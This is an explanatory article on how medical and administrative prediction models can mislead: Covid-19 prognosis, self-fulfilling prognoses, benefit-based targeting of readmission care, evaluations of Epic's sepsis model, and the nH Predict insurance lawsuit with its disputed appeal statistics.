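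A poor proxy and decision dependency can also occur together, because treatment can change how well the label matches the outcome. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient outside a care-management programme who has an undiagnosed heart attack. Inside the programme, the same patient might avoid the heart attack but be wrongly diagnosed with one.

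They also re-analysed the data from the spending algorithm. Among patients without high medical need, the cost label wrongly indicated high need for 37% of those outside the programme and 64% of those enrolled. Among patients with high need, it missed 39% of those outside the programme and 13% of those enrolled. Closer supervision would explain these differences, since it generates costs of its own, but the hospital did not enrol patients at random, so some of the gap may come from which patients were enrolled. A developer who corrects for only the poor label or only the programme's effects can still end up with an unreliable model.

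### What the Covid-19 models estimated

Developers often recommend models for decisions that their analysis doesn't support. In *The Disconnect Between Development and Intended Use of Clinical Prediction Models*, Prosepe, Groenwold and colleagues (2022) reviewed 33 papers that had appeared by early May 2020 on models that predicted how Covid-19 patients would fare. For each paper, they compared the model's recommended use with how the analysis handled treatments that began after the prediction.

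Of the 33 papers, 21 (64%) recommended their model for decisions about starting treatment without an analysis that suited this use. Twelve of the 21 did not mention later treatment, five mentioned it but did not account for it, and four counted treatment as part of the bad outcome, for example by predicting "death or intensive care". Another seven papers (21%) were unclear about what risk they estimated. The analysis clearly matched the stated aim in only five (15%), all of which set out to predict a combined outcome. None of the 33 estimated what would happen to patients without the treatment.

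Prosepe and colleagues examined how much the choice matters, using records of 22,251 people in Dutch hospitals who had tested positive for the virus in 2020. They built four models from the same data, each handling intensive care differently. The last column gives the estimated 28-day risk for a 75-year-old man with two other medical conditions.

| Question the model answers | A suitable use | Estimated risk |
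|---|---|---|
| Will he die, given current care? | Telling patients what to expect | 40% |
| Will he die or enter intensive care? | Choosing who should get a new vaccine first | 46% |
| Will he die without having entered intensive care? | Estimating risk while he stays on the ward | 33% |
| Would he die if he could not enter intensive care? | Deciding who needs an intensive care bed | 39% |

The ranking of patients changed as well as the percentages. The model that predicted "death or intensive care" gave people under 70 relatively high scores, because they were likely to get an intensive care bed but unlikely to die. A hospital that used those scores to assign beds would partly repeat its earlier decisions about who should have one.

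A developer can choose the right quantity to predict and still estimate it poorly. The 39% in the last row is almost certainly too low, because if intensive care saves lives, the risk without it should be higher than the 40% under current care. Prosepe and colleagues blame the dataset's lack of oxygen levels and breathing rates, which doctors would have considered when choosing whom to move to intensive care.

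The right outcome to estimate depends on the hospital's goal. If intensive care beds are scarce, the hospital might give them to the patients who would do worst without one, which requires estimating *Y*(0), or to those who would do best with one, which requires estimating *Y*(1).

### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A second problem, besides past treatment, is that the score affects future treatment once a hospital starts using it. The results of that treatment then enter the records that the hospital will use to judge the model.

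van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they stop getting radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it was helping.

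Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy doesn't help patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone gets radiotherapy | Only slow-growing tumours get it |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at six months, slow-growing tumour | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Alive at six months, fast-growing tumour | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| The model's AUROC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Twenty more people died, yet the model now looks better because the new policy widened the gap in survival between the two groups. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful policies like this one could raise the AUROC by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects were not unusually strong.

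A rise in AUROC can be a good sign. If the centre had previously given nobody radiotherapy and then started giving it to the patients with better prospects, a wider gap in survival would mean that those patients were living longer. To interpret the change, the centre has to know which patients it treated before and which it treats now.

A calibration check, by contrast, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. It wouldn't show whether the cause was a bad policy or a badly fitted model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their simple setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment can't have improved treatment decisions. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment had no effect. Their setting has one yes-or-no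 input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, and they leave more realistic versions to future work.

Developers often respond to poor calibration by retraining the model on recent data, but this can make matters worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A model gives patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance of survival. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO to anyone below 10%, so these patients go without it and die. When the developer retrains the model on the new records, it predicts a 0% chance of survival. If ECMO technology improves, the hospital won't find out that it could now use it to save some of these patients.

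Both examples are hypothetical, but doctors do use prognosis this way. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention scores for small cell lung cancer that are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. If doctors withdraw life support from a patient in a coma because they predict a poor outcome, the patient dies and the prediction looks correct (Mertens, King and colleagues, 2021, *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*).

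Many of these patients might have died anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* counts those cases as self-fulfilling too, because the prediction still affected how the patient died. In the records, these deaths look the same as those of patients who would otherwise have recovered, so doctors can't learn from their mistakes.

A useful model can also appear to fail because doctors act on its warnings. Suppose a model estimates that each of 100 patients with serious infections has a 40% risk of dangerously low blood pressure in the next six hours. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, and only 10 of the patients develop it. The model seems to have overestimated the risk fourfold, but its warnings may have prevented 30 emergencies. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that staff may lose trust in such a model and stop using it.

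### High risk does not mean high benefit

Even a good estimate of each patient's risk without treatment isn't enough to choose whom to treat, because the benefit of treatment is how much it reduces that risk, E[*Y*(0) − *Y*(1) | *X*]. A patient whose risk falls from 60% to 50% gains less than one whose risk falls from 30% to 10%.

*A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (Marafino, Schuler and colleagues, 2020) examines this problem in a programme at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in Northern California. The programme aimed to keep patients from returning within 30 days of going home. A model estimated each patient's risk of readmission or death, and everyone at 25% or above got follow-up phone calls from a case manager and an early appointment with their own doctor. Developers had built the model from records that predated the programme, so its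 scores roughly estimated patients' risk without the programme.

The study used about 1.5 million hospital stays from 2010 to 2018. It applied a causal forest, a method that sorts patients into small groups with similar records and compares outcomes within each group between those who got the programme and those who did not. The estimated benefit was largest for patients with a predicted risk of about 15–35% and tended to shrink at higher risks. Patients below the 25% cut-off accounted for 63% of all readmissions because there were so many of them.

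Marafino and colleagues then estimated how many readmissions the hospitals would have prevented in 2018 under alternative policies that enrolled the patients with the largest estimated benefit within each band of risk.

| Who gets the programme | Patients enrolled | Readmissions prevented | Enrolments per readmission prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a risk of 25% or more (actual policy) | 39,985 | 1,246 | 33 |
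| Top 10% by estimated benefit | 18,993 | 1,461 | 13 |
| Top 20% by estimated benefit | 39,648 | 2,478 | 16 |
| Top 50% by estimated benefit | 102,534 | 4,458 | 23 |

The policy highlighted in the paper's abstract could prevent nearly four times as many readmissions, but it would enrol more than twice as many patients. The fairest comparison is between the first and third policies, which would enrol almost the same number of patients. In that comparison, choosing patients by estimated benefit prevents about twice as many readmissions.

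Even this doubling is uncertain, because nobody assigned patients to the programme at random. The alternative policies spread places across all bands of risk, so about four in five places would go to patients below the cut-off, whom the programme had never enrolled. The estimates for these patients therefore depend on what happened to higher-risk patients with broadly similar records. Marafino and colleagues checked their method against an earlier analysis of the actual policy and got a similar total (1,246 readmissions prevented, against 1,210), but that check covers only patients above the cut-off. They recommend a randomised trial comparing the two ways of choosing patients.

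The outcome measure, readmission, is also a proxy. The study estimated that the programme increased the chance of readmission for some patients, mostly those who were sicker when they left hospital. The programme taught patients which symptoms should bring them back, so some of these readmissions may have been necessary. A hospital that chose patients only by the estimated effect on readmissions would exclude people whose lives the programme might save.

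The finding concerns one programme of phone calls and appointments, so it does not prove that high-risk patients gain little from treatment in general. A more intensive programme might help the sickest patients most. But the hospitals could not have learned from the risk scores alone which patients their programme was helping.

### When risk is still a reasonable guide

E[*Y* | *X*] is the right quantity for uses that don't involve changing anyone's treatment. For example, a hospital can use predicted deaths to compare its results with those of hospitals that have healthier patients, and a doctor can tell a patient what usually happens under current care.

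Risk can also guide treatment when the score is close to the risk without treatment and benefit rises with that risk. The first condition is plausible if few similar patients got the treatment in the past, or if it didn't exist yet. To see how the second can hold, suppose a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks in everyone who takes it. Someone with an untreated risk of 20% gains five percentage points, while someone with a risk of 4% gains one, so ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. Van Amsterdam and colleagues expect cholesterol-lowering drugs to generally benefit everyone somewhat, and people at high risk more.

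The allocation of donor livers is another example. The MELD score predicts whether a patient with liver failure will die within three months, and transplant services prioritize patients with high scores. According to Marafino and colleagues, these are also the patients who benefit most, so the policy saves more years of life overall.

Sometimes treatment makes more sense for patients with a low risk of death. Recovery from a joint replacement is slow, and patients see the full benefit only after a year or more, so those who die sooner go through surgery for little gain. A model that predicts death within a year can help surgeons avoid such operations. Ruling out the patients most likely to die would be a mistake if they were also the ones who most needed a new joint. The researchers who proposed the idea checked for this, using earlier treatment for joint problems as a measure of need, and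 found no sign that these patients had greater need.

Palliative care aims to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life. Developers have built models that predict death within 12 months to find patients who would benefit from a palliative care consultation. Marafino and colleagues argue that such models will pick out many people who can't benefit much, such as sedated patients on ventilators, and miss people with a low risk of dying soon who could benefit for years. For patients with cancer, guidelines recommend starting palliative care early, and some trials suggest that the best time is at diagnosis.

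## What did hospitals take a sepsis score to mean, and what did it predict?

Hundreds of American hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores adult patients from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Its maker, Epic Systems, also supplies the hospitals' electronic records. Staff get an alert when a score reaches the cut-off their hospital has chosen. An Epic spokesperson told TechTarget that the score shows "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis" and that the model is meant to find patients whom staff might otherwise miss. A nurse could reasonably take an alert to mean that a patient has, or will soon have, sepsis that nobody has noticed, but Epic did not train the first version to predict that.

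### When does sepsis begin?

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality.

No definitive test for sepsis exists, and it is hard to tell when sepsis begins. In a hypothetical case, the blood pressure of a patient with an infection begins to fall at 6:00. At 7:00 a doctor orders a lactate test, which can show that organs are short of oxygen. At 8:00 the doctor orders antibiotics and a blood culture, which looks for bacteria. Two weeks later, a clerk adds a sepsis code to the bill. An alert from a model at 7:30 would come half an hour before the antibiotics, but the doctor has suspected sepsis since at least 7:00.

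Researchers and officials in the United States mostly rely on three definitions that a computer can apply to hospital records.

| Definition | Main use | What the records must show |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | A culture, antibiotics and worsening organ function |
| SEP-1 | Medicare's reports on hospital quality | Signs of inflammation throughout the body and organ dysfunction |
| Adult Sepsis Event | National disease tracking | A culture, sustained antibiotics and organ dysfunction |

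Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event both require a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody suspects an infection, the patient does not count as having sepsis, however ill they are.

### What version 1 learned to predict

Epic built the first version of its sepsis model from the records of three health systems, using a form of logistic regression. The inputs included vital signs, laboratory results, procedures and medicines. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis cases from billing and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, a doctor who helped evaluate the model at Michigan, described its target as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

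This target has the same weakness as the heart attack labels, because patients may never have received the code if doctors missed their sepsis. Billing practices also differ between hospitals and between departments in the same hospital.

Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, call this *label leakage*. Information that reflects the doctor's own conclusion gets into the prediction and makes the model look more accurate than it is.

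An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics early for 40 of them, and also for 95 of the 950 patients who never develop it. A model that scores everyone with an antibiotic order as 1 and everyone else as 0 has an AUROC of 0.85, which is higher than Epic reported for version 1. But it scores all ten patients whose sepsis the doctors overlooked as 0. Before any doctor has acted, it scores everyone as 0, and its AUROC is 0.5.

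Prasad (2023) warns that some early-warning algorithms could indicate a misleadingly low risk simply because nobody ordered tests. A doctor who sees the low score may then feel even less need to order them.

### The 2021 evaluation and Epic's reply

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis model. In 2021, Singh and other researchers at Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, using a definition of sepsis closer to the government's. They counted only scores from before the patient met that definition, and found an AUROC of 0.63.

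At a cut-off of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis and missed 1,709. In 660 of the 843, the patient got antibiotics in time anyway. That leaves 183 stays in which an alert might have made a difference, or about one in 38 stays with an alert.

Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the low cut-off would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while ward staff would use a higher one. It said hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and pointed out that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients.

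Epic is right that hospitals choose the cut-off, and finding 183 more patients in time would be a benefit. But raising the cut-off to reduce false alarms would also miss more sepsis cases, on top of the two-thirds already missed. It wouldn't change the AUROC, which covers every cut-off.

Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. Singh said that Epic's own analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition wasn't clinically meaningful. An earlier study, *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), used diagnosis codes to decide who had sepsis. Its team included an Epic employee. By that standard, 18% of stays involved sepsis, compared with 7% in the Michigan study. The model's AUROC was 0.73, and its positive predictive value was 44% at a cut-off of 5, compared with 12% at Michigan. The hospitals and methods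 differed too, but a model will usually do better when its evaluators use a label like the one it was trained on.

Even in Bennett and colleagues' Colorado study, the alerts may have come late. The score reached the cut-off a median of seven hours after the patient's first lactate test. The model didn't run in the emergency departments there, which may explain some of the delay.

### Counting only the scores that came before doctors acted

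The 2021 evaluation excluded scores calculated after the patient met the definition of sepsis, but doctors often act before then. Kamran and colleagues studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the definition. They treated the first of these orders as a sign that someone already suspected sepsis, and compared three ways of evaluating the same model.

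| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

The first row includes scores from patients who already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure how well the model gives early warning. The last row is closest to what a hospital wants from an alert, and there the model did no better than guessing.

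Label leakage probably explains only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Earlier prediction is harder for any model because less information is available. Septic patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders on file at the time of the first order, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, with no information about doctors' current orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. That is a fall of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, and the difference of 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much Epic's model lost because it relied on doctors' orders.

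The scoring method, which uses only the highest score from each stay, may also have contributed. The strictest test cuts off a septic patient's record at the first order, perhaps after a few hours, while a patient nobody suspected of sepsis may have several days to reach a high score by chance.

Version 1 also gave little warning at two county emergency departments in Houston. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied both departments throughout 2023 and found that half of the septic patients who triggered an alert did so only after sepsis, as defined by Sepsis-3, had begun. The median warning time was zero minutes.

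### Can a late alert still help?

After the study by Kamran and colleagues, an Epic spokesperson said other organisations had tested the same model in clinical use and reported that it benefited patients, according to *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Some evidence supports this. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of version 1's alerts in its emergency department. Patients whose care teams received the alerts got antibiotics faster and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A before-and-after study at another hospital found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after alerts began. Dutta and colleagues consider that study prone to bias because it identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis may also record milder cases. A third study found no improvement in how quickly patients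 got antibiotics.

The trial is the strongest of these and is compatible with Kamran and colleagues' results. MetroHealth sent the alerts to pharmacists as well as doctors. Even when a doctor already suspects sepsis, an alert can get the patient antibiotics sooner. So version 1 may have been useful as a prompt to act, even if it was poor at finding patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis.

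### What changed in version 2

In 2022, Epic released a second version that replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a company spokesperson's statement that this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model. The new model relies less on antibiotic orders, according to company documents obtained by STAT and described in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. It also combines many small decision trees instead of giving each input a single weight. Epic began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own records before using it.

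*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 patient visits in four health systems, all of which had adjusted it to local data. Version 1 ran in the background on the same patients. To compare hospitals fairly, the study used the cut-off at each one that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
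|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before the patient met Sepsis-3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Cut-off that caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that cut-off | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at every site and every cut-off. On the same patients, version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 and its positive predictive value from 7% to 14%. The researchers also ran the check that version 1 had failed at Michigan, counting only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, and version 2 lost little accuracy.

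The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the new target, because Epic changed the inputs, the type of model and the local training at the same time. It also didn't measure whether patients did better.

The new target still depends on what doctors do, because a patient meets Sepsis-3 only after someone orders a culture and antibiotics. A septic patient who never gets them counts as not having sepsis in both training and testing. When Wong and colleagues measure accuracy "before clinicians acted", the sepsis cases they count are all patients whom clinicians eventually treated. Their results therefore don't show how well version 2 finds septic patients whom doctors would never have suspected.

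Live alerts can also be self-fulfilling, because they may prompt doctors to order the culture and antibiotics that Sepsis-3 requires. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, because recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the switch and the hospitals had already been using version 1's alerts. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians, and still got an AUROC of 0.89 on Sepsis-3, within the range found at the four health systems. Alerts therefore probably don't account for most of version 2's accuracy.

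According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

### One set of scores, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 on local records at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the northeastern United States, with Sepsis-3 as the label. They ran it on 198,494 hospital visits there and checked the scores against all three definitions. The table gives the positive predictive value at cut-offs that balance missed cases against false alarms.

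| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Median time from arrival to onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 6.8% | 5.8 hours |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 11.4% | 4.1 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.7 hours |

The model does best under a different definition for each statistic. Its AUROC is highest under SEP-1, although it was not trained on that definition. Its positive predictive value is highest under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 classifies more than twice as many patients as septic, so more of the alerts are correct. Unlike positive predictive value, AUROC does not depend on how common the condition is.

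A single model's AUROC differed by 0.09 depending on whether sepsis was defined by SEP-1 or the Adult Sepsis Event. A hospital therefore can't tell from AUROCs which of two products is better if one was tested on the first definition and the other on the second.

Which of the three definitions is best depends on how the hospital will use it. Judged against doctors' reviews of medical records, the infection criteria in Sepsis-3 catch more true infections than those in the Adult Sepsis Event, but they also include more patients without an infection. SEP-1 is the relevant outcome for a hospital that wants to improve its Medicare quality reports. To treat patients sooner, a hospital needs a definition that marks the onset of sepsis early, and neither Medicare nor the research community designed theirs for that purpose.

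Dutta and colleagues also repeated the test that Kamran and colleagues had introduced. Excluding scores recorded after the first order for a culture or antibiotics made no difference for Sepsis-3. Excluding scores recorded after the first *lactate* order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. At Michigan, a lactate test was often the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis, so the lactate cutoff may be the more demanding test, and version 2 may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions.

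The evidence on this point is mixed. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the same restriction reduced the AUROC by no more than 0.02. At Mass General Brigham, a measure that summarises positive predictive value across all cut-offs rose from 0.24 to 0.38 as the AUROC fell. This suggests that the restriction also changed which patients were in the comparison, so the two AUROCs may not be directly comparable.

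### A score of 60 is not a 60% risk

Dutta and colleagues state that a score of 60 from version 2 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. Even at cut-offs so high that few patients reached them, no more than half of the flagged patients developed sepsis. But a scale from 0 to 100 is easy to read as a probability, and Bennett and colleagues described version 1's output as the "model-estimated probability of developing sepsis".

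The results from the four health systems also show that the scores overstated the risk of sepsis. At Emory, every flagged patient had reached at least 37. If the scores were accurate percentages, at least 37% of these patients should have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. At MetroHealth, the flagged patients had reached at least 35, and 20% developed sepsis.

A score can still be useful if it puts patients in roughly the right order, but it is dangerous to read the number as a probability. A doctor who believes a patient has a 60% chance of sepsis might start strong antibiotics without looking for another explanation, and a family who hears that figure might agree to treatment they would otherwise question.

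### The same cut-off in different hospitals

A model with a good target can still work poorly in a new hospital. Version 1's accuracy varied across nine hospitals, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The model was less accurate at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

Training version 2 on local data did not remove this variation. The cut-off that caught 60% of cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory. Michigan would have missed more cases using Emory's cut-off, while Emory's staff would have had more alerts using Michigan's. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model predicts sepsis better when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long and complicated stay. At Emory, 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

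How quickly a hospital runs blood tests also affects how many sepsis cases the score can catch. Epic advises hospitals to ignore version 2's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who became septic within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. A cut-off that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan catches only about 42% of all cases there.

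### Too many alerts

Most alerts would be false even if the label were perfect and the model suited the hospital, because sepsis is uncommon. About 35 of every 1,000 patients in the Emory analysis developed sepsis. The model flagged 21 of them and about 60 of the other 965. So only about a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis, even though the model left 94% of the patients without sepsis unflagged.

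Those figures count each patient once and treat an alert as correct if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know whether the patient is about to become septic. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each high score, the positive predictive value fell to between 3% and 5%, so staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

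Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two methods at three hospitals near Boston. They tested version 2 of the model, which had no local training, and staff could not see its scores. When they counted each stay once, the AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When they checked the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis followed in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

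Counting each stay once makes the model look more accurate because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Patients with sepsis stayed for a median of 6.8 days. The drawback of the hourly method is that its results depend on how far ahead the researchers choose to look. Lack of local training may also have lowered the result. At Mass General Brigham, where the model had been trained on local records, a different score-by-score analysis with the same eight-hour window gave an AUROC of 0.84.

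Hospitals often silence repeat alerts for several hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. Silencing does not make the remaining alerts more accurate, and it can hide a useful one. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing for eight hours after each alert, the AUROC fell to 0.53. Patients who developed sepsis had often triggered a false alarm earlier in their stay, and the silencing that followed blocked the alert that would have come just before they became septic.

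## How do forecasts become decisions on insurance cover, sentences and families?

A nurse who gets a false sepsis alert can often discover the error by examining the patient. An insurer that stops paying for nursing-facility care, or a judge who chooses prison over probation, may never learn what would have happened otherwise. Organisations built or used the four systems below for decisions like these.

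| System | What it predicts | What the decision-maker has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | How long a patient will stay in a nursing facility | Whether the patient still needs to be there |
| COMPAS | Whether police will arrest an offender again | What sentence the offender should get |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether the authorities will remove a child from home | Whether to investigate a report about the child |
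| Smart Check | Whether an investigation will find a problem with a welfare application | Whether to investigate the application |

### nH Predict and the end of a nursing stay

About half of the Americans eligible for Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people, are covered by private plans called Medicare Advantage. After a hospital stay, such a plan pays for a skilled nursing facility only while the patient needs daily nursing or rehabilitation that would be impractical to provide elsewhere. UnitedHealthcare and some other insurers use a contractor to manage these stays, naviHealth, which UnitedHealthcare's parent company has owned since 2020.

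naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a new patient with earlier ones. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), it estimates how long the patient will stay, how much function they may regain, how likely they are to return to hospital, and where similar patients went afterwards.

Patients leave nursing facilities because they recover, go back to hospital, have a relative who can take them in, or lose their insurer's payments. A forecast of 17 days therefore means that patients with similar records stayed about 17 days under the payment decisions of the time. It can't show that 17 days was enough. This is another case of decision dependency, with the insurer's past decisions affecting the outcome as a doctor's treatment would.

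In the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), eight patients or their representatives allege that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to cut off care. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in a fall at 91. UnitedHealthcare paid for his care from 1 July 2022, around when he began physical therapy, and stopped on 20 July. His family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died a year later.

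The plaintiffs also allege that managers set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the forecast, and disciplined or fired staff who departed from it. If that is true, the forecasts would have looked almost free of error when compared with actual stays, because patients would have left when payment stopped on the predicted day.

UnitedHealth denies all of this. It says that about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve care, but only the contractor's roughly 122 doctors can refuse it. It says these doctors review each case against Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. The company also says that its coordinators stopped using the tool for admission requests in May 2023, and that naviHealth does not use it for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals.

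According to UnitedHealth, coordinators use nH Predict to help set the date of a patient's next review. On that date, the coordinator either extends the stay or refers the case to a doctor, who may end it. A short forecast could therefore lead someone to consider stopping payment sooner, even if every doctor ignores the forecast. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use their own clinical judgement to set the dates. Its records could show how closely forecasts, review dates and denials are correlated.

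The public statistics can't show whether nH Predict increased denials. A Senate investigation reported in 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after 2019, when it began using both naviHealth and nH Predict, so either the contractor or the tool could have caused the increase. UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the tool for the types of care that naviHealth denies most often. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that federal inspectors found naviHealth refused 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, compared with 14% for nursing facilities. The first two services are more intensive and have their own criteria, so the comparison doesn't show that the tool has no effect on denials. But if naviHealth wasn't using the tool for those services at the time, it can refuse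 a great deal of care without it.

### Why "90% of appeals succeed" is not an error rate

The best-known claim about nH Predict is that it has a 90% error rate. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the claim was still spreading on social media as breaking news in September 2026. The number comes from the plaintiffs in the lawsuit, who say that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. They plead this "upon information and belief", meaning that they believe it but have not yet proved it, and UnitedHealth denies it.

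Even if the figure is right, it describes only the denials that somebody appealed. Let *a* be the share of denials that patients appeal, *r* the share of those appeals that succeed, and *w* the share of the remaining denials that were wrong. If every successful appeal marks a wrong denial and every failed one a correct denial, the share of all denials that were wrong is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

Appeals data supply *a* and *r* but say nothing about *w*, which could be anything from 0 to 1.

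Two recent sources give real values for *a* and *r*. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for nursing facility admission handled by 19 insurers in June 2024. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers advance requests for every kind of care.

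| Denials covered | Appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing facility admissions | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| All requests for advance approval | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |

A 95% success rate on appeal is compatible with almost any error rate above 17%. The actual rate depends on which denials people appeal. If families and doctors mostly contest the plainly wrong ones, the rest may be largely sound. But many of the rest may also be wrong if the patients with the best cases are too ill or confused to appeal. The inspector general concludes more cautiously that insurers at first refused some patients care they needed, and that the denials nobody appealed are a cause for concern.

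The plaintiffs put the appeal rate much lower, at 0.2%, but that figure comes from a KFF study of a different market, the plans that Americans under 65 typically buy under the Affordable Care Act. At that rate, appeals would overturn about 2 in every 1,000 denials.

A reversal doesn't always prove that the denial was a mistake, either. KFF notes that the first request may simply have lacked the right documents. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth usually gives in or doesn't show up when a case reaches a judge, which would produce reversals even if the denials were right. A patient's condition can also change between decisions. By the plaintiffs' account, Glennette Kell won an appeal on 27 September 2023, when reviewers found it was too early to end her nursing care. On 10 October the same organisation rejected her appeal against a later denial, and the two rulings could both be right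 or both be wrong.

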